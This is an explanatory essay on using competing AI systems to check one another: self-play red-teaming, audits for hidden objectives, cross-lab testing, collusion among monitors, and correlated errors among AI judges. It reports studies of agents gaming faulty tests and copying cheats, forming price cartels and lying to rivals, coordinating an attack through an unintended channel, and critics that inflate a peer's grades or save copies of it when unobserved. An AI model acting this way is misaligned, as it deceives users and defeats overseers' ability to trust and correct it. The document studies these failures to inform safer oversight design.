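*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender at the same time through self-play. The attacker is rewarded for getting a harmful answer and the defender for avoiding one, with a separate guard model judging the results. Compared with training a defender against a fixed attacker, this method improved safety robustness by a further 17.33%. The attacker's requests also stayed more varied than those of an attacker trained alone. That makes sense, because an attacker can keep repeating one successful trick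 against a fixed defender, but a defender that learns will soon resist it.

The twelve benchmarks also covered harmless requests and the ability to follow instructions, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The Qwen models kept or improved their ability to follow instructions, while a Llama model lost a little. The models had between three and fourteen billion weights, so the result is better evidence about the method than about its effect on a leading model today.

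If the guard model fails to recognise some kind of harm, training neither rewards the attacker for eliciting it nor penalises the defender for producing it. The finished defender can therefore inherit the guard's blind spots, just as a model trained by debate can inherit its judge's errors.

The training algorithm uses each attack to adjust the defender, so no person has to act on the attacks. One company can own both the attacker and the defender without much of a conflict of interest, because it loses nothing when an attack succeeds and learns where the defender needs work. It has less reason to welcome the discovery of a serious fault in a finished model a week before launch.

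### Auditors

An auditor looks for unknown faults in a finished model. Its success is therefore hard to measure, so researchers plant faults and see whether the auditor finds them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes a model that the company trained to pursue a hidden objective. Teams of researchers who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Anthropic compares auditing a model to King Lear's test of his daughters' love, which they knew was a test. By July 2025 the company was using AI agents for such investigations, and its *Alignment Science Blog* reports that they uncovered hidden goals in tests.

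In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle. They gave an investigating agent different tools and compared how often it succeeded with each. The most effective tools had other models write varied prompts for the target, which suggests that an auditor working alone tends to ask too narrow a range of questions.

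Success also depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. Targets trained on invented documents were easier to audit than targets trained on demonstrations. Better training against confessing also made audits harder. An auditor's success rate on one set of models therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even if the faults are the same.

In these tests, the targets resisted because the researchers had trained them not to confess. A released model may have a fault that nobody planted and not try to hide it, or it may hide a fault in a way that nobody thought to train. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company. That is a useful minimum, but open sabotage should be the easiest kind to find.

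The developer normally decides what to do about an auditor's findings, but machines are starting to do some of this work too. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced A3, an agent that corrects safety failures in other models with little human involvement. Anthropic later described agents that repaired ten such failures. It warns that audits of this kind are "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and says it did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training. If the auditor's score guides the repairs, a model may learn to pass the audit while keeping the fault, much as Alice learned to satisfy her judge. When one company owns the auditor, the repairer and the target, nobody in the arrangement has an independent reason to suspect this.

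In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to build test situations for other models. Its code is open, so other organisations, including Anthropic's competitors, can use it to audit Anthropic's own models.

### Companies that test a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at keeping a secret when instructed to. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but gave more made-up answers.

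Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models and found no serious misalignment, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often. Each company decided for itself what to do about the other's findings. OpenAI replied that GPT-5, released in the meantime, was substantially better in several of the relevant areas.

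A competitor brings tests that the developer would not have thought of. Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which OpenAI described as more specialised than its own priorities. But a company's tests also reflect the weaknesses of its own models. People working for OpenAI had found some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and the company then gave them to Claude. Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI said one would expect, but it may have had other weaknesses that these prompts did not test.

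The grading was not entirely reliable either. OpenAI used an automatic grader, and in one jailbreak test the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the grader's errors. OpenAI had a commercial reason to leave the score uncorrected, since that would have made its competitor Anthropic look worse, but it also knew that Anthropic was about to publish a report on OpenAI's models.

Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models are the clearest case of real opposition, because the two companies have different owners and compete for customers. But the tester depends on the company it tests for access. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. OpenAI had a motive to check Anthropic's models, but it lacked what Madison called the "constitutional means".

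In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had later come close to a more formal arrangement. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. It would have covered only models already on sale, so any warning would have come after release. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that in July Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, had called for competitors to review the most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort.

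The deal reached the contract stage and then lapsed, and nobody has said publicly why. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests some obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, and can use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A company that releases a model after a competitor's written warning has also created evidence against itself, so the first company to accept such tests takes on a legal risk that the others avoid. Ehsan concludes that the arrangement can hardly stay voluntary. But a competitor cannot stop the release, so this legal risk is what would give its warning some force.

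Ehsan also worries that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would keep smaller firms out without making anyone safer. Competition law is supposed to prevent such arrangements, but it may also discourage honest cooperation. In September 2026, two US senators proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about certain dangers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google, saw no need for a waiver.

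A company can also test a competitor's models without a joint exercise. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Publication puts some pressure on the developers, but Anthropic alone decided which cases to publish.

For now, the companies are turning to outside auditors instead of competitors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. An outside auditor has no competing product to sell, which removes one reason to distrust its findings. However, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model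 is safe*, reports doubts about the science of such evaluations and the evaluators' independence. The companies will choose their own auditors, contrary to Madison's rule about appointments.

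## Would rival machines stay rivals?

Setting one machine to check another works only if the checker reports what it finds. Two machines may each gain more by covering for the other than by reporting it, at the expense of the people relying on them. Researchers call this *collusion*. The proof that advisers with opposite biases will tell the truth does not cover collusion.

### A society of rival machines

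In the largest version of the idea, many AI systems with different owners and aims compete across society without a single supervisor, and each has reasons to expose what the others do wrong, as newspapers and rival firms do now. The science-fiction writer David Brin has argued for such an arrangement, and the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes new technologies, defends one in its book *Gaming the Future*. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), an essay written in reply, explains the book's hope that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the United States constitution. In the book's view, people will do well as long as all dealings are voluntary, and a single AI with power over the world must be prevented at all costs, even if its builders mean well.

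The essay replies that the constitution works partly because politicians have only a limited ability to collude. AIs may be much better at it. They could exchange parts of their internal representations instead of putting each idea into words, and finish a negotiation in seconds that would take people days. The essay compares our position to that of cats. Cats have trained humans to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate to spay cats, including cats they get along with very well, and cats can't take part in that discussion.

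Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, contains the best-known form of this objection. He imagines twenty superintelligences (machines far more capable than any person), each with a different goal. He expects they would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because a party to a bargain has to predict whether the others will keep to it. The superintelligences could do this by reasoning about one another's code, which people could not do.

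Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a machine that checks another's work. Suppose a machine designing some new technology secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the machine checking the design secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that will kill its employers. Yudkowsky adds that a checker of human intelligence could not verify it, so this bargain needs machines well beyond that level.

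### What there is to bargain over

Machines with different goals can still gain by cooperating. Suppose a designer and a checker both want a data centre that people control, and each values it at 100. If the checker reports the designer's trick, people keep the data centre and the checker earns a reward it values at 5. If the checker keeps quiet, the two machines take the data centre and split it evenly. Each would prefer to have all of it, but a half worth 50 is still better than the 5 the checker would get for reporting, or the nothing the designer would get if reported.

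No deal can raise both machines' rewards when they divide a fixed total, as they do in debate training. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, for example, Alice's and Bob's rewards always added up to 1. A fixed total protects the judge only if the models pursue nothing except the reward. If training has also given them another aim, such as avoiding replacement, both can advance it at the same time.

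Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, doubts that such machines would hide their aims as patiently as Yudkowsky supposes. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people would have very little chance of controlling incredibly powerful AI systems with the wrong aims. But he argues that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive-looking things, which selects against any system that holds back. By the same logic, training will favour a critic that reports faults over one that keeps quiet about them. But training cannot penalise a critic's silence about faults that nobody knows of, which are the faults people most need it to report.

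Machines would also have trouble trusting each other when they bargain. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* points out that one machine may not know whether another is really running the code it displays. According to the essay, AIs of roughly human ability would probably find such bargains hard, though it leaves open what people would do with the extra time this gives them.

### Drexler's six conditions

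Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish superintelligences. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he proposes dividing any large task among many systems. Some would compete to propose and criticise plans. People would choose a plan, advised by systems that compete to find its problems. Specialised agents would carry out the steps, and other systems would monitor the work and report to people.

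His opponents often claim that very capable systems would inevitably collude. To refute that, he needs only one workable arrangement in which they would not. He lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion, and the water utility's valve schedule can illustrate them:

1. Many machines would have to take part. Twenty critics will find it harder than two to keep quiet about dirty water in the hill district.
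2. One defector can ruin the scheme. Any single critic can stop the schedule by pointing to the pump's rating, which the manager can look up.
3. The machines differ in their histories and objectives. One critic earns its reward by finding contamination risks and another by finding wasted money, and they learned from different records.
4. Information flows only through limited channels. The critics report to the manager and cannot write to one another or to the planner.
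5. Each machine makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do. A critic that starts afresh with every plan cannot collect a favour tomorrow for its silence today.
6. The machines lack shared knowledge of their situation. A critic that doesn't know how many others are reading the plan, or whether the utility planted the fault as a test, can't tell whether silence is safe.

The first two conditions are strongest together. Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of reporting a fault they would all benefit from hiding, and they decide independently. The fault stays hidden 81% of the time with two critics (0.9²) and 12% of the time with twenty (0.9²⁰).

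But the manager must then take every lone objection seriously, and critics also raise false alarms. If each of the twenty wrongly objects to 5% of sound plans, again independently, 64% of sound plans will draw at least one objection. Without an easy way to test objections, the utility would soon start ignoring them.

Drexler argues that sensible engineers would meet most of these conditions anyway, since varied proposals and independent critics improve the answers. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* agrees that the burden is bearable but doubts that a typical software developer would take it on unless worried about collusion. It gives the plan a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

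Isolating agents from one another may reduce their efficiency less than one would think. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 software projects. Forty-five agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure a model's output. Agents working separately found 21 flaws while producing 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the 266 were outside the core code that the separate agents had instructions to search. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Unlike most large software projects, however, a search for flaws divides easily into separate jobs.

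### Twenty copies of one critic

The 12% figure assumes that the critics decide independently. Twenty copies of one model, reading the same plan with the same instructions, may be closer to a single critic whose answer is counted twenty times. If they all decide alike, the secret survives 90% of the time, however many copies the utility adds.

Copies may not need a channel to coordinate. A copy can reason that the others, being identical, will reach whatever conclusion it reaches. Its choice is then between all of them reporting and all of them keeping quiet. If they would all gain from silence, each keeps quiet. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but a machine could act on it whether or not it is.

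Anthropic found that copies of a model converge on the same choices without any agreement. When 30 agents running on the same model began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". But their similarity did not lead them to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to betray a partner although both do better by cooperating. The agents all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

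A designer can partly solve the problem by counting all copies of a model as one source of evidence. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it monitors, ideally from a different family, which he says is less common. Using a different model avoids identical copies, but it doesn't remove the errors that models share because they learned from similar text.

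### Cartels and truces

Current models will collude for money, at least in games. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell identical goods, bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, every customer goes to the cheapest seller, so the sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

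Much simpler programs collude too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The algorithms exchanged no messages, and nobody had programmed them to collude.

These results don't refute Drexler, because the game had several of the features that he says make collusion easy. A few similar agents played repeatedly and could see each other's prices. The sellers also weren't dividing a fixed total, since they could all earn more if prices were high. But the experiment does show that removing the private channel is not enough to prevent collusion if the agents can still observe one another's behaviour.

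Training can make such behaviour more or less likely. Anderson reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels and lied to rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this to business-specific training and to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents running on the same model incompatible jobs. Each had to convert the same shared program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended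 in a truce that all three agents accepted.

In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which is about the best one could hope for. In several Mythos 5 runs, they settled the conflict themselves by testing whose version ran best. The agent using the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. Three users with incompatible wishes could not all have won, and a contest is better than sabotage, but the agents decided a question that belonged to the users. They struck this bargain without people and without any special insight into each other's code, though Yudkowsky's prediction concerns far more capable machines and far higher stakes.

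### How cheating spread through teams

Machines can also stop checking each other without agreeing to, by picking up bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, as if a test for an adding program required 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code always failed that test. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write special rules to satisfy them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the required wrong answer.

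Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. He traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed the sentence from the team instructions and left the record empty, 4 of 68 did.

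Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect, because nobody assigned the teams to one group or the other, and a team in which somebody had already cheated was probably more likely to have a problem that was easy to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents who cheated from 44% to 96%. With gpt-4.1 the share went from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra was less easily swayed, going from 17% to 58%.

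Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid used an AI reviewer, running on the same model as the workers, to read the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, almost always marked as rejected, 59 cheated as well.

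The table compares other ways of discouraging agents who could see a cheat.

| Measure | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| The same note (gpt-5.6-luna) | 95% | 81% |
| A heading saying that the record was for information only (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
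| An honest agent's note in the record | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, before any acceptance | 64% | 21% |

The timing of a warning mattered a great deal. After the same chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no verdict on the cheat, and 82% cheated when it showed the cheat as accepted. A second warning also helped. In teams with one cheater and no verdicts, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

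Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours. He planted one persistent cheater in every network, along with 64 honest agents. On one problem, cheating reached 30% after three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. Evidently, one cheater does not always lead others to cheat, and two problems are too few to tell how often it does.

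The habit of cheating could carry over to the next problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, although that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

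### Imitation is not agreement

Each of Vaid's agents could pass the test by copying a cheat, whatever its teammates did next. A cartel member, by contrast, charges a high price because it expects the others to do the same, and the scheme collapses if they don't.

Team membership may not have mattered much either. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when he attributed it to a teammate. This result fits both of his explanations, which are that agents take the label "accepted" as permission and that they learn a working method from the code. Permission alone had an effect, since some agents cheated after reading the sentence about acceptance, even with no code to copy. The method probably mattered too, because many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

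The difference affects what a supervisor should do. Offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses gives each member a reason to betray the rest, but it would do little about Vaid's agents, which had not conspired. Deleting rejected code from the shared record might reduce imitation, though Vaid leaves that for future research. It would not stop two sellers that can see each other's prices.

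A real incident described by Anderson had features of both. Agents that OpenAI was testing for security skills coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face, through a channel nobody had intended them to have. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI wiped the channel without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. No evidence has emerged that any of them tried to report or stop the others. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests.

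OpenAI believes part of the cause was training its models to work as subordinates to other agents, which taught them to defer. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the same models as rivals. Companies want agents that cooperate on large jobs, but a good critic has to be willing to delay the work.

### Models that protect other models

Experiments in 2026 tested whether a model would protect another from being switched off. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, led one in which one model, the critic, had to grade another. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the critic in some cases graded honestly when it thought people were watching, and at other times altered the scores or saved a copy of the other model. The instructions did not mention protecting the other model, and the critic learned about their relationship from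 documents it came across during the task.

*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) treats such behaviour as the third of three kinds. In the first, models resist changes to themselves, and in the second, they turn to blackmail when threatened with replacement. The paper uses the three kinds to organise the evidence and does not claim that models pass through them in order. It also describes a controlled experiment on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash.

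It is hard to tell from an inflated grade why the critic inflated it. Human writing includes many stories about loyalty, and a model trained on it may respond to documents describing a relationship by continuing that kind of story. It might also avoid causing anything irreversible. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the critic grade an ordinary program under threat of deletion, or a model it has no information about. The motive matters less to someone relying on the grade, because the grade is wrong either way.

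The setup does suggest withholding information about the relationship from the critic. The critic could act on the relationship only because it had read about it, and Drexler's conditions would prevent that. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky lists withholding information from AI systems and having them check one another as separate hopes. Here the two would work best together, because the critic can grade the work without being told what will happen to the model that produced it.

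### Borrowing from the cartel police

People have long experience of breaking up collusion among themselves. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people have used into five groups and suggest how each could apply to AI agents. Only some of these have been tested on AI systems.

| Method | Example among people | Version for AI agents | Tested on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion | Yes, on simple pricing programs |
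| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity or a bounty for the agent that reports | A detailed proposal for pricing programs |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Overseer agents, random audits | Partly, in Vaid's experiments on imitation |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Single decisions, restricted messages, varied models | Yes, on language models |
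| Governance | Agencies rotate their staff | Rotating models, staged release, an off switch | Mostly proposals |

Chica and colleagues (2024) tested sanctions by simulating competing platforms that learned to set prices. Without sanctions, the platforms reliably learned to collude. The researchers then added a penalty for charging more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as they increased it. They could apply this penalty because a program can compare prices automatically. Nobody has a comparable way to detect when a critic has found a fault and left it out of its report.

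Keppo and colleagues (2025), cited by Idowu and colleagues on market design, found that language models colluded less when there were more of them and when they were more varied. This supports two of Drexler's conditions, although the finding comes from a market and not from models that check each other's work. Anthropic's price game suggests that restricting messages may not be enough on its own to prevent collusion.

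Some of the remedies conflict. Drexler would limit communication between agents, but a warning in the team chat was among the most effective measures in Vaid's experiments. A designer could close the channels between agents and keep one open to a human supervisor, who could pass warnings on. Warnings would still get through, but they would arrive later, and Vaid found that they largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat.

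Punishment also requires an offender that stays identifiable. A fined truck maker still has to do business under the same name the next year, but a developer can slightly change a sanctioned model and release it as a new one. Idowu and colleagues add that nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent.

Leniency may in principle be the best remedy for collusion between machines, because it gives each conspirator a reason to betray the others and does not require anyone to detect the conspiracy first. Banerjee (2023) worked out a version for pricing algorithms, in which the first seller to cut its price gets a guaranteed income if the others cut theirs to punish it. If the guarantee is believable, the sellers return to competitive prices at once and nobody has to pay it.

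A critic that reports a conspiracy is harder to reward correctly. Rewarding reports encourages false ones, just as rewarding Bob for Alice's defeats taught him to quibble. When a company confesses to a cartel, it hands over emails and documents that investigators can read. But an AI agent might correctly report that two others are hiding messages in ordinary-looking text and still be unable to give the manager any evidence she can check.

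## How much is agreement between similar machines worth?

Two machines that never collude can still approve the same bad plan if they make the same mistake. When both of the water manager's systems approve a plan, her trust in it should depend on how often both are wrong about the same plan.

### Two machines and ten thousand questions

Suppose two machines each answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is right on 95% of them. If their errors are independent, an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other, so both are wrong on 5% of 5% of the questions, or 25. Now suppose both are wrong on 3%, or 300, while each machine is as accurate as before, with 500 errors.

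| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,300 |
| One right, one wrong | 950 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 300 |
| Agreement | 90.5% | 96% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 99.7% | 96.9% |

When the two machines share errors, one in 32 of their agreed answers is wrong, compared with one in 362 for the independent pair. The second machine exposes only 200 of the first machine's 500 errors when their errors overlap, compared with 475 when they are independent. Yet the pair with shared errors looks better to anyone who doesn't know the right answers, because it agrees more often and raises less than half as many alarms.

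The correlation between the errors, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two machines that are always wrong together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the rate of joint errors as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. In the example, 3% = 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%, so ρ is about 0.58.

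Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, without letting them reason first. They corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three collections of harder claims, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%.

They also devised a check that needs no answer key. Each machine separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both machines accept both claims, they must share an error. On the harder collections, this check alone proved that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. The water manager could ask her models whether the pressure in the hill district stays above the safe minimum and, separately, whether it falls below it. If the models answered yes to both questions,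 she would know they shared an error. But the check would miss models that got both answers backwards, because their answers would be as consistent as correct ones.

### Why five judges may count as two

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for consulting more judges. Under his *jury theorem*, if every judge is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as judges are added, and approaches certainty. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time, which is the chance that exactly three, four or five of them are right (0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277). If every judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

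When judges' errors are correlated, statisticians can calculate an *effective number* of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Five judges with a ρ of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges can never bring the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

The formula is about averaging errors. If five judges each estimate a quantity, their average is about as noisy as the average of 1.7 independent estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which by this formula makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. Some correlation is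 unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

The effective number does not determine how often a majority is right. Suppose three machines answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 20 wrong, and any two are wrong together on ten. All three might fail on the same ten questions, and each might fail alone on ten more. The majority is then wrong on ten questions. Or each pair might fail together on ten questions that the third machine gets right. The majority is then wrong on 30, which is worse than any single machine. In both cases, the correlation is 0.375 and the effective number is 1.7.

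*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of machines do not determine how often all of them fail at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 makers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas an estimate from the pairwise correlations gave 2.3%. The models may have given different wrong answers to these problems, in which case a user would at least have seen them disagree.

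*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their effective number was 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The answer key in this experiment was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six. That estimate somewhat overstates people's independence, because it draws each answer at random from the pool and so ignores any habits that particular people share.

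### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another.

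Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. On those, 23 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of them never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent.

The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, including the one by the most experienced programmer of such systems. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

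In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with an expected 115 if the programs had failed independently. Many had computed the circle through three points, although the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

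Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 tests on average and three programs voting by majority failed 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst trio failed 419, so voting removed the unusual mistakes but left many of the common ones.

Results were similar on other programming tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 problems from twelve models. Combining five programs by voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

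### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Two machines that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer, but when a question has several wrong options they may disagree, which alerts the user to a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models that are both wrong agree. On one public set of 14,042 questions, two such models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

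Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated people taking the same exam would choose the same wrong answers more often than random choice predicts. Using random choice as the baseline therefore overstates how much the machines' similarity contributes to their shared errors. But this doesn't help someone relying on the answer, who is misled when both machines make the same mistake, whatever the reason.

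*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two machines are after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Two machines that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each machine gives to each option.

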